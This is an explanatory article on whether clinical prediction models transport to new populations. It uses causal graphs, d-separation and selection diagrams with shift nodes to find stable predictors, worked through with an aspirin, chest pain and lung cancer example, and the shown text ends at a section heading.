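# Using causal graphs to judge whether a prediction model will work in a new population

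## Why prediction models fail in new populations, and what a causal graph adds

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a person has or will develop a disease from predictors that a clinician can record, such as age, symptoms, laboratory results, or an X-ray. This probability is written P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y among people with the same predictor values X. Developers estimate P(Y | X) in one group of patients, the source population, and clinicians then use the model in another, the target population, which may be a different hospital, a different country, or the same hospital ten years later. A model transports if it works about as well as its users need in the target population without refitting, and many models do not. An analyst can often use a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, to work out before deployment which predictors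 will keep their relation to the outcome.

A prediction model can work in two main statistical senses, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the disease. It discriminates well if it ranks people with the outcome above people without it. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the "c-statistic" of the medical literature when the outcome is yes-or-no. The AUC is the share of all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient has the higher predicted risk. If two sick patients get risks of 30% and 60% and two healthy ones get 10% and 40%, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

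A model can rank patients well and still give them badly wrong risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as an example. Its AUC in a validation study of 894 women was 0.91. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get advice against the more extensive operation.

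In new populations, models can lose calibration or the ability to rank patients by risk. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, lost its calibration but kept its ranking. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites EuroSCORE's record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. In a separate study of 104 cardiovascular models, ranking got worse, with the median AUC falling from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Part of that drop arose because the new data came from clinical trials, whose patients tend to resemble one another and are therefore harder to rank. Adjusting for this raised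 the median to 0.68, which accounts for about a third of the loss.

A more recent example involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a widely used commercial model in four US health systems. The first version had an AUC of 0.65 in one system and 0.84 in another. The second did better, at 0.82 to 0.92, but each system had first fine-tuned it on its own patients, so these figures do not show how well it would work in a new system without fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 in one system and 37 in another. A hospital that used another hospital's alert threshold could miss far more cases than it had planned for.

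A similar outcome frequency doesn't guarantee that a model will work in a new population either. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, researchers applied a model from one hospital, unchanged, to a second with a similar readmission rate. The AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and the calibration slope fell from 1.00 to 0.81 (a slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme). The second hospital contributed only 127 patients, 29 of whom were readmitted, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

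### Names for the changes, and what the names leave out

Machine-learning researchers classify differences between populations by the part of the probability distribution that moves. The joint distribution of predictors and outcome factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*). In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not, perhaps because a new treatment protocol has altered what the same features imply for a patient. In label shift, the frequency of the disease, P(Y), changes, but how the disease presents, P(X | Y), does not. Butler and colleagues add a fourth type, in which P(X | Y) changes but P(Y) does not, as when new imaging equipment produces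 different pictures of the same disease.

Label shift changes P(Y | X) even though the disease itself has not changed. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and in 10% of people without it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the symptom a 47% risk of having it. In a clinic where only 2% have the disease, the risk is 14%. A model from the first clinic would therefore overstate the risk for patients with the symptom in the second clinic more than threefold.

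Each type of shift has a standard remedy. For label shift, the analyst puts the new disease frequency into Bayes' rule. For covariate shift, the analyst uses importance weighting, which means refitting the model on the source data while giving more weight to the kinds of patients who are more common in the target population. Refitting is worth doing even though P(Y | X) has not changed, because a model trained on limited data fits best for the kinds of patients who were common in the source data.

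Choosing a remedy requires knowing why the data differ between populations. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that performs impressively and passes every internal check at the hospital that developed it, but is inaccurate at a second hospital. Investigators find that the input data are distributed differently there. They try importance weighting, but performance barely improves. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different data in each. If, for example, the second hospital's monitors read heart rate ten beats per minute too high, a patient with a recorded rate of 110 there has a true rate of 100. Giving extra weight to patients from the first hospital with a recorded rate of 110 cannot help, because their hearts really were beating at 110. The remedy is to correct the readings. Reweighting would have been sensible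 to try if the patients had differed and the monitors had agreed.

Outcomes from the second hospital would have shown that P(Y | X) had changed, but these are usually unavailable before deployment. Even with them, the change could have several explanations. The two hospitals may differ in the mechanism of the disease, the distribution of an unrecorded common cause, or how patients enter the dataset. Butler and colleagues point out that all of these can produce the same statistical pattern but need different solutions.

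Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show that the same data can require different adjustments depending on how they arose, although their example concerns the effect of a treatment rather than a prediction. A trial in Los Angeles measures the effect at each level of a variable Z, which has a different distribution in New York. If Z is age, the right estimate for New York averages the age-specific effects over New York's ages. If Z is instead language skill, it affects neither treatment nor outcome but is correlated with age, which nobody measured. In that case, if the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers simply acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by Z would make it wrong. Any distribution of treatment, outcome and Z that fits the language story also fits the age story, so choosing the correct formula requires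 knowing how the data arose, however much observational data on those three variables is available.

### An example: aspirin, chest pain and lung cancer

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives an example in which developers want to estimate the probability that a patient has lung cancer from records of whether the patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. The developers have no record of who smokes.

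Aspirin use therefore suggests that the patient may be a smoker, and it changes how much a lack of pain should reassure the doctor. Aspirin's effect on pain is the same in every hospital, but prescribing habits vary. Doctors in one hospital may give aspirin to nearly every smoker and doctors in another to very few. A model that estimates P(lung cancer | chest pain, aspirin) in the first hospital depends on that hospital's prescribing habits, so it will systematically misjudge patients who take aspirin in hospitals where habits are very different. Collecting data on more patients from the first hospital would not correct this error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the probability in that hospital.

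### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph puts this kind of story into a form that an analyst can check by rule. It is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held constant, would change the probability of B. The parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows straight into it, and its descendants are all the nodes that one can reach from it by following arrows forward. "Acyclic" means that no such route leads back to where it began. The aspirin story needs four arrows:

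smoking → lung cancer → chest pain

smoking → aspirin → chest pain

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one. An analyst who draws no arrow from smoking to chest pain assumes that smoking affects pain only through cancer and aspirin. In general, once the values of a variable's parents are known, only its descendants can help further in predicting it.

The rest of the method depends on conditioning, which means looking only at people who share a value of some variable. Every prediction model conditions on its predictors, since P(Y | X) is a probability among people with the same X. How conditioning affects the association between two variables depends on how the arrows between them are arranged, and there are three possible arrangements.

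In a chain, such as smoking → lung cancer → chest pain, the two ends are associated. Conditioning on the middle variable removes the association along that path, so among people with lung cancer, smoking and chest pain are no longer associated through cancer.

In a fork, such as lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin, the two end variables share a cause, so people who take aspirin have more lung cancer even though aspirin does not cause it. Conditioning on the middle variable also removes the association here. Among smokers alone, or among non-smokers alone, aspirin use would not help predict lung cancer through this path.

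A collider is a node where two arrows meet head to head, as chest pain does in lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin. Two causes of a common effect can be independent, but conditioning on the effect creates an association between them. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one of them is a tail. Before the report, the second coin could be either a head or a tail whatever the first one is. After the report, if the first coin is a head, the second must be a tail. In the same way, among patients without chest pain, those who take aspirin are more likely to have lung cancer than we would expect from the other arrows alone, because the aspirin may be hiding the pain. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider has the same kind of effect, usually weaker.

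These facts combine into one rule for graphs of any size, d-separation (the d is for "directional"). DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, adapted from Judea Pearl's book *Causality*, teaches it as a matter of tracing paths. To find out whether two variables are independent given a set Z of known variables, list every path between them, ignoring which way the arrows point. A path is blocked if either of these holds:

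- some node on it that is not a collider belongs to Z;
- some collider on it is outside Z, and so are all that collider's descendants.

If every path is blocked, Z d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given Z in every distribution the graph allows, however strong the arrows are. If any path is open, they may be associated given Z.

An example from DAGitty illustrates the rule with the path x → r → s → t ← u → v → y, plus an arrow from t to p. With nothing known, the collider at t blocks the path, so x and y are independent. If p is known, the path opens because p is a descendant of t. If r is also known, the path is blocked again because r is the middle of a chain. Adding a predictor can therefore create or remove an association, depending on the predictor's position in the graph.

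### Where the idea came from

Two lines of research applied causal graphs to the problem of transferring results between populations. In the first, *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) separated causal prediction, which goes from causes to an effect, from anticausal prediction, which goes from effects back to a cause. Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to draw a 7 produces the image. The paper assumed that the process turning cause into effect is independent of how common each cause is. Under this assumption, a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X) in causal prediction, whereas in anticausal prediction P(Y | X) changes whenever P(Y) does. The analysis covered only two variables with no unrecorded common cause, and the paper credited Amos Storkey with describing some of the cases in 2009.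 In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled that the group first had the intuition that causal mechanisms should stay the same under covariate shift, then noticed how many classifiers predicted causes from effects. In the second line of research, *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) added markers to a causal graph to show where two populations may differ. Its aim was to apply treatment effects found in an experiment to a population that researchers can only observe, but a short section near the end also applied the diagrams to prediction and classification. Subbaswamy and colleagues made prediction the main purpose. They call a predictor stable if it is independent of everything the markers represent, and present this as the predictive counterpart of Pearl and Bareinboim's direct transportability, where a relation holds in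 the target population without any adjustment.

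## Drawing the graph and marking what may differ

Unlike in the aspirin example, where the graph was given, developers of a real model have to draw their own. They start by specifying the outcome, the time of prediction and the target population.

The direction of some arrows depends on when the prediction is made. Suppose a model estimates whether a patient with chest pain has lung cancer now. The cancer causes the pain, so the pain is an effect of the outcome. If the model instead estimates whether a patient with known cancer will die within a year, today's pain comes before the outcome and cannot be its effect. For this reason, Butler and colleagues limit predicting causes from their effects to diagnostic models, which estimate a present condition. The differences that matter also depend on the target population. Laboratory results need no shift node if both hospitals use the same laboratory,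 but they probably need one if the second hospital is abroad.

The developers then list the variables, including those that nobody recorded. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) advises making this list without regard to the available data and keeping each variable specific ("years of schooling" rather than "education"). Leaving out an unrecorded variable can reverse the conclusion. If the aspirin graph omitted smoking, the only path from prescribing habits to lung cancer would run through aspirin use and chest pain, and knowing whether the patient takes aspirin would block it. An analyst would wrongly conclude that P(lung cancer | chest pain, aspirin) is the same in every hospital. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of health research articles, found an unobserved variable in only 37% of the 144 articles whose graphs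 were available.

Graphs in that review had 12 nodes and 29 arrows on average. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, so such a graph leaves 37 pairs unjoined, and each missing arrow assumes that neither variable directly affects the other. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an arrow between every pair and asking experts which arrows they can justify removing. They tried this in a workshop on online consultations in English general practice, with 20 patients, clinicians, researchers, health service commissioners and industry representatives. The groups did not get through all the arrows in two and a half hours. They talked mostly about common causes of the treatment and the outcome, and the research team had to finish the graphs afterwards.

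Published studies can supply arrows too. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* (Ferguson, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives a protocol for turning the conclusions of each study in a literature review into parts of a graph. Few researchers document their arrows this carefully. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 graphs from four leading journals. The researchers who drew them gave no basis for the arrows in 50 graphs and reported expert involvement in only 11. In 39 cases, the variables they adjusted for did not match their own graph. They left out common causes shown in the graph in 19 cases, added variables it did not call for in 23, and did both in a few. They drew nearly all of these graphs to estimate the effect of a treatment or exposure.

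### The selection diagram

Once the arrows are in place, the analyst adds a shift node to every process that may differ between the populations. The result is a selection diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim define it with a structural causal model, in which each variable V_i has its own equation:

V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i stands for the parents of V_i, U_i for all the influences on it that the graph leaves out, and f_i for the function that turns these into a value. For chest pain, the parents are lung cancer and aspirin, and U includes things like heartburn and injuries. Let the source population follow one such model, with functions f_i and background distributions P(U_i), and let the target follow another, with f_i* and P*(U_i). Both models have the same causal graph G. The selection diagram then contains:

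- every arrow in G;
- an extra arrow S_i → V_i wherever f_i might differ from f_i*, or P(U_i) might differ from P*(U_i).

Suspecting that a variable's mechanism differs between the populations is enough reason to add an arrow to it from an S node. Changing the value of the S nodes means switching populations, so P(Y | X, s) is the probability of Y given X in the source population and P(Y | X, s*) is the same probability in the target. If Y is independent of the S nodes given X, the two are equal.

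Subbaswamy and colleagues adapt the definition to models whose future hospitals are still unknown. In their version a marked process may vary arbitrarily across any number of environments, and each shift node points to one variable only. An analyst who has drawn a node with two arrows splits it into two nodes. Their diagram for the lung cancer model adds one arrow to the four that the example already had:

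S → aspirin

Most of the diagram's assumptions concern the three variables without a shift node. The developers assume that smoking is equally common in every hospital, that neither smokers' nor non-smokers' risk of lung cancer varies by hospital, and that cancer and aspirin affect pain in the same way everywhere. The assumption about pain is plausible because it is mostly a matter of physiology. The assumption about smoking is harder to defend, because smoking rates vary a great deal between countries and decades. If they differ between the hospitals, so does the overall frequency of lung cancer, and the diagram needs a second shift node.

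Leaving out a shift node, like leaving out an arrow, is a claim that the analyst has to defend (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*). But if every variable has a shift node, the populations may have no process in common, and then nothing learned in one applies to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that placing the nodes takes more knowledge than drawing a graph for one population.

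### One graph, two positions for the node

Moving a shift node can change the right prediction even if the arrows and the data stay the same. For example, the graph might be disease → symptom. In the first clinic from the label-shift example, 10% of patients have the disease, 17% have the symptom, and a patient with the symptom has a 47% risk of the disease. In a new clinic, only 11.4% of patients have the symptom on record, and nobody knows yet who has the disease.

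If the shift node points to the disease, the symptom still occurs in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Since 11.4% of all patients have the symptom, 2% must have the disease, and a patient with the symptom has a 14% risk of disease.

If the shift node points to the symptom, 10% of patients still have the disease, and the new clinic must see or record the symptom less often. Symptom rates of 60% in sick patients and 6% in healthy ones would also produce 11.4%, and they give a risk of 53%. Other pairs of rates also fit but give different risks, so the analyst cannot work out the risk from the new clinic's records if the node is in this position. The analyst also cannot tell from those records which position is right.

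Similarly, in Pearl and Bareinboim's example of age and language skill, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged if the shift node points to skill, but it may not if the node points to age.

### A checklist of differences

Butler and colleagues sort differences between healthcare datasets into three groups by source. An analyst can go through the groups in turn and ask whether each variable needs a shift node. The researchers do not claim that the list is complete or that the groups never overlap.

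Population differences include differences in patients' age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and other illnesses, and in how common, severe or long-standing the disease is. A model developed on hospital admissions may be miscalibrated in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. Analysts usually mark these differences with a shift node on a variable near the start of the graph, such as age or smoking, or on the disease itself. Referral is harder to place because it affects who appears in the data, so the analyst needs a sampling node, which records whether a person entered the dataset.

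Hospitals also differ in how they treat patients and record what they find. One clinic may measure its patients' height and weight, while another relies on what patients report. Two nurses can give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness. A software update can change a scanner's images. Better diagnostic tests can move patients from an early cancer stage to a later one without any change in their health or treatment. Shift nodes for these differences should point to the treatment or the recorded value, so the graph needs separate nodes for a patient's true weight and recorded weight.

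Finally, the meaning of a diagnosis can change. Sepsis-2 defined sepsis by signs of inflammation, while Sepsis-3 defined it by signs of organ dysfunction, which changed who counted as having it. COVID-19 did not have its own ICD-10 code until April 2020, and clinicians recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Here the shift node points to the recorded diagnosis. When that diagnosis is the outcome, the model was trained to predict something that the target hospital now counts differently.

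A node is easy to miss, even with the checklist. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts a diagnosis of lung cancer from smoking and weight loss, as the health service extends screening to more people. Screening finds cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight, so Butler and colleagues draw one arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. But wider screening should also find more cancers, which seems to call for another arrow from the policy to the diagnosis.

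### The four-stage roadmap

Butler and colleagues include drawing the diagram in a four-stage roadmap: problem conceptualisation, causal description, feasibility analysis and deployment strategy. The roadmap is meant to help organise decisions, and they expect developers to return to earlier stages when a later one fails. One of their worked examples is a model that predicts whether a person will have severe dementia in two years.

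In the first stage, the developers choose the outcome, the predictors and the settings where clinicians will use the model. Here the predictors are the biomarker p-tau217 and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. In the second stage, they draw a graph in which unrecorded neurodegeneration affects both predictors and the outcome. A shift node points to the prescription because some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced and others at the first signs. A model trained where doctors prescribe late would associate a prescription with imminent severe dementia, so it would overstate the risk where doctors prescribe early.

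In the third stage, the developers judge whether a usable model is possible. They check whether enough stable predictors remain, whether the hospital has the computing power, and whether privacy rules allow updates after deployment. In this case the biomarker appears stable but the prescription does not. In the fourth stage they choose a method. Here they drop the prescription and predict from the biomarker alone, but if they have data from the new clinic beforehand, they can keep the prescription and reweight.

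The case for the biomarker depends on there being no shift node on neurodegeneration. Butler and colleagues describe a model built on research data and then used in ordinary clinics. If research volunteers tend to have less advanced neurodegeneration than clinic patients, neurodegeneration needs a shift node too. The same biomarker level would then generally correspond to different risks in the two settings, and dropping the prescription from the model would not be enough to make it work in clinics.

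### Checking a draft

Missing arrows in a graph imply that certain variables are independent given others, and developers can test these implications in their data. The free software package dagitty, which Textor, van der Zander and Ankan (2025) document in *Graphical Analysis of Structural Causal Models*, lists them for any graph. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* describes a common test. To test whether Y is independent of X given Z, the analyst regresses Y on X and Z and checks whether the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of X is close to zero. A linear regression can miss nonlinear dependence.

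The aspirin graph has two such implications. Among people with the same smoking status, aspirin use should be unrelated to lung cancer, and among people with the same cancer status and aspirin use, smoking should be unrelated to chest pain. Both involve smoking, which the developers did not record. Each pair of the three variables they recorded is associated, whether or not one conditions on the third, so the developers have no independence to test in their data. To test either implication, they would need to ask at least a sample of patients whether they smoke.

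With larger graphs, some tests will fail by chance or because of trivial departures, and it is hard to say how many failures are too many. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) shuffle the variable names among the nodes many times and compare the original graph's number of failures with those of the shuffled graphs. In their simulated and real datasets, the test did not reject the true graph and was likely to reject wrong ones. However, a graph can fail fewer tests than its shuffled versions and still have several wrong arrows.

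Developers often use failed tests to revise the graph. In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, a study of dementia prediction, researchers drew a first graph from the literature, then added 13 arrows based on test results and their own expertise. Each added arrow removes an implication that could fail, so the revised graph passes more easily on the same data, and new data would give a fairer test.

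A graph can pass every test and still be wrong. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) explains that even perfect knowledge of all the independences usually leaves several graphs that fit equally well. The graphs disease → symptom and symptom → disease are an example, since neither implies any independence. The true direction determines whether a model predicts from causes or from effects, and therefore how a change in disease frequency affects it. Software can list the equivalent graphs, but a clinician has to rule out the wrong ones.

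Tests within one population also give no information about the shift nodes, because everyone in the data comes from the same place. An analyst needs data from both populations to check them. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) pools normal data with data from a disturbed system, adds a column F recording which of the two each row came from, and adds a node F to the graph with one arrow into the variable known to have caused the disturbance. Developers could do the same with a column for the hospital. If smoking has no shift node, its frequency should be the same in both hospitals. If chest pain has no shift node, patients with the same cancer status and aspirin use should report pain equally often in both. Only the check on pain needs diagnoses, which developers rarely have from the target hospital before deployment. Such checks can also mislead if the data include only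 certain kinds of people. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) illustrates this problem with a study limited to patients with one disease.

### When experts disagree

Different groups know different things about a process. In the workshop that Rodrigues and colleagues ran, the final graph for one question contained 15 common causes of the treatment and the outcome. Participants and researchers both named seven of them. The researchers alone, working from the literature, named six more, including the patient's gender and the number of patients per provider. The other two, the patient's level of English and digital literacy, came only from the participants. Both could easily differ between areas, so they would be serious omissions for a question about transport. *Building causal models in pain research* describes a similar process, which starts with separate graphs from the literature,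 researchers and people with chronic pain, and then combines them.

Rodrigues and colleagues resolved the disagreement by keeping all 15 variables. A disputed shift node can also be kept, because adding one removes an assumption, though too many shift nodes may leave no predictor the analyst can rely on. This approach does not work when experts disagree about an arrow's direction, because drawing it both ways would create a loop.

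For disputes of this kind, *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends drawing a few rival graphs. Its advice is about which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect, but it also applies to prediction. If two variables are in dispute and each has two plausible roles, there are four graphs. For each disputed role, the analyst must state whether the mechanism is documented or hypothetical, and give a citation if it is documented or a substantive reason for considering it if it is hypothetical. The analyst then reports the result under each graph without averaging the results. If a set of predictors is stable under all four graphs, the dispute does not matter for that set. If it is stable under only two, the developers know which question they have to settle before they use the model.

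### What the notation leaves out

A selection diagram requires both populations to have the same variables and the same arrows, but they may not. One hospital might prescribe aspirin by a protocol that ignores smoking, so the arrow from smoking to aspirin exists only in the other hospital. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest starting from the target population's graph and adding shift nodes. According to Pearl and Bareinboim, this is not enough if the source has arrows that the target lacks, or if cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two populations. Those cases need a more elaborate notation.

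A shift node also shows only that a process may differ, not by how much. Butler and colleagues point out that if a shift is weak, many approaches may work, including leaving the model alone. The form of the shift can matter too. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, a drifting reference voltage adds roughly the same error to nearby channels, so technicians can largely remove it by comparing channels with one another.

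*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) takes the size of the differences between populations into account when estimating treatment effects. The source and target must still share the same variables and graph, but the method returns an interval for the effect instead of a yes-or-no answer on whether it transports. The analyst declares how much the marked processes may differ between source and target, and the method learns one map from the source model to the target model. The interval contains the true effect for every target within the declared range. The method works only for linear models, and it assumes that the graph is correct and that the source model has no error.

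One test of the method used data on tree cover and dissolved oxygen in Portland streams, with 247 samples from the source streams and 100 from a creek held out as the target. The actual shift was 1.165 on the method's scale. The sharper of the method's two intervals contained the true effect at all four levels of tree cover once the declared range reached 2, the first value tested above the actual shift. Choosing the range that best fitted the target's observational data gave 0.2, and the sharper interval then missed the true effect at all four levels. So in this example the size of the shift had to come from knowledge of the streams, just as the position of a shift node does.

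Some differences may not fit into a graph. Butler and colleagues mention workflow, policy targets, funding allocation and professional norms, and think these could matter as much as the differences that can be drawn. A shift node on aspirin covers a change in prescribing whatever its cause, including a new policy. But a target for shorter emergency waits might change which tests doctors order, whom they admit and what they write down, so an accurate graph might need a shift node on almost every variable. Butler and colleagues recommend studying such arrangements directly, alongside the causal model, in the place where the prediction model will be used.

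## Testing which predictors are stable

Once the shift nodes are in place, an analyst can use the diagram to test any set of predictors. A set Z is stable if it d-separates the outcome Y from every shift node, which means that conditioning on Z blocks every path between them. In that case

P(Y | Z, s) = P(Y | Z, s*)

and a model that estimates P(Y | Z) correctly in the source population also estimates it correctly in the target. The literature sometimes calls this property S-admissibility. It concerns only the probability of the outcome given the predictors, as Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, so the predictors themselves may be more or less common in the target. In one of their examples, a model predicts cardiovascular disease from smoking and statin use, and the target population has fewer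 smokers and doctors who prescribe fewer statins. The two predictors still pass the test if no other cause of the disease differs between the populations.

The test can guarantee that P(Y | Z) is stable, but not that it is unstable. If a path is open, P(Y | Z) will usually differ between populations, but it can be the same for particular parameter values.

### Three graphs with two variables

The simplest cases have one predictor and one outcome, which are associated because the predictor causes the outcome, the outcome causes the predictor, or they share a cause. In each case below, the shift node points to the cause. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first two cases with Alzheimer's disease, assuming that the predictor and the disease have no common cause.

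In their first example, the predictor is APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease:

S → APOE ε4 → Alzheimer's

Conditioning on the variant blocks the path because the variant is the middle of a chain. Suppose that, among older people, 30% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers have the disease, and that half are carriers in one population but only a tenth are in another. A model that uses the variant gives the right risks in both populations. A model fitted in the first population without the variant would give every older person a risk of 20%, but the average risk in the second is 12%, so leaving the variant out makes the model unstable.

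In their second example, the predictor is a high level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which the disease causes:

S → Alzheimer's → high tau

In the label shift described earlier, the shift node points directly at the outcome, so no variable lies between them to condition on, and no set of predictors is stable. If 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it have high tau, a person with high tau has a 50% risk in a population where 20% have the disease, and a 35% risk where 12% do.

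The aspirin example contains a common cause. Leaving chest pain aside for a moment, and letting the frequency of smoking vary, the graph is:

aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer, with S → smoking

Suppose lung cancer affects 30% of smokers and 10% of other patients, and doctors give aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of the others. If half the patients smoke, a patient on aspirin has a 26% risk of cancer. If a fifth of them smoke, the risk is 20%. Conditioning on aspirin does not block the path from the shift node through smoking to cancer, because aspirin is not on that path. Only conditioning on smoking blocks it. If the hospital records smoking, the model can use it with or without aspirin. If the hospital does not record smoking, no set of predictors is stable.

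If the shift node in the second Alzheimer's graph pointed to tau instead, perhaps because laboratories use different cut-offs for a high level, the path would be S → high tau ← Alzheimer's. Conditioning on tau would open this path, so the model would be stable only if it left out tau.

### The aspirin example in numbers

In the full aspirin example, the shift node points to aspirin and nobody has recorded smoking. Two paths connect the shift node to lung cancer:

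S → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer

S → aspirin → chest pain ← lung cancer

With two recorded predictors, there are four sets to test. If the model uses neither, both paths are closed, because each contains a collider. If it uses only aspirin, the path through smoking opens. If it uses only chest pain, both paths open, because pain is the collider on one and a descendant of the collider on the other. If it uses both predictors, aspirin blocks the path through pain, but the path through smoking stays open. As Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude, only the empty set is stable.

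To see how much this matters, suppose that half the patients smoke, and that the cancer risk is 30% for smokers and 10% for others. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of other patients, and hospital 2 does the reverse. Cancer and aspirin affect pain in the same way in both hospitals:

| | Takes no aspirin | Takes aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Has lung cancer | 80% have pain | 40% have pain |
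| No lung cancer | 20% have pain | 10% have pain |

In hospital 1, 80% of the patients on aspirin are smokers, so 26% of them have cancer (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1). Of every 1,000 patients on aspirin, 260 have cancer, and 104 of these have pain. Of the 740 without cancer, 74 have pain. A patient with pain who takes aspirin therefore has a cancer risk of 104/178, or 58%. In hospital 2, only 20% of the patients on aspirin are smokers and only 14% have cancer, so the same calculation gives 56/142, or 39%. The table below shows the risks that models with different predictors should give in each hospital.

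| Predictors used | Patient | Cancer risk, hospital 1 | Cancer risk, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | 20% | 20% |
| Aspirin | Takes aspirin | 26% | 14% |
| Chest pain | Has pain | 47% | 53% |
| Chest pain, aspirin | Has pain, takes aspirin | 58% | 39% |
| Chest pain, aspirin, smoking | Smoker with pain, takes aspirin | 63% | 63% |

For patients who have pain and do not take aspirin, the risks are the other way round, at 39% in hospital 1 and 58% in hospital 2. A model from hospital 1 that used both predictors would therefore give patients with pain the wrong risks in hospital 2 and rank them in the wrong order.

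Dropping aspirin from the model reduces the error but does not remove it, even though the biology of the remaining predictor, pain, is the same everywhere. Cancer patients are more likely to smoke, and the hospitals have different prescribing habits, so 65% of cancer patients take aspirin in hospital 1 and 35% in hospital 2. Because aspirin relieves pain, 54% of cancer patients have pain in hospital 1, compared with 66% in hospital 2. About 15% of patients without cancer have pain in both hospitals. This makes pain a stronger sign of cancer in hospital 2, so even a model without aspirin as a predictor depends on prescribing habits.

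The stable model gives every patient a risk of 20%, which is correct on average but doesn't help in deciding whom to investigate. Graph surgery, explained in a later section, can recover some of the lost information.

Recording smoking would help more. Smoking blocks the first path and aspirin blocks the second, so a model with smoking, aspirin and chest pain is stable. If the model omits aspirin, it is unstable because the path through pain is open. Among smokers without pain, the cancer risk is 20% in hospital 1 and 13% in hospital 2. Among smokers with pain, it is 63% in both, but only because, in this example, aspirin halves the frequency of pain in people with and without cancer alike. An analyst who compared only the patients with pain would wrongly conclude that the model was stable.

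### Searching a larger graph

Testing every set of predictors by hand soon becomes impractical, since ten predictors already make 1,024 sets. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, give a procedure that starts with all the recorded predictors and follows open paths outwards from the outcome, shortest first. Whenever an open path that may vary between populations ends at a predictor, the analyst deletes that predictor and continues with the rest. Subbaswamy and Saria count a path as one that may vary if it contains an unrecorded common cause.

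In the aspirin example, the shortest open path of this kind is lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin, so the analyst deletes aspirin. That opens the longer path lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin → chest pain, so the analyst deletes chest pain too. Subbaswamy and Saria's own example has the same arrows. Its model predicts meningitis from blood pressure and the use of beta blockers, drugs that lower blood pressure, and smoking is again unrecorded. The analyst deletes beta blockers first, then blood pressure.

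The procedure always ends with a set of predictors that has no suspect open paths, but it can delete more predictors than necessary. A second pass therefore restores any deleted predictor that has an open path to the outcome but no suspect open path, given the predictors still in the model.

### Why "use only causes" is too simple

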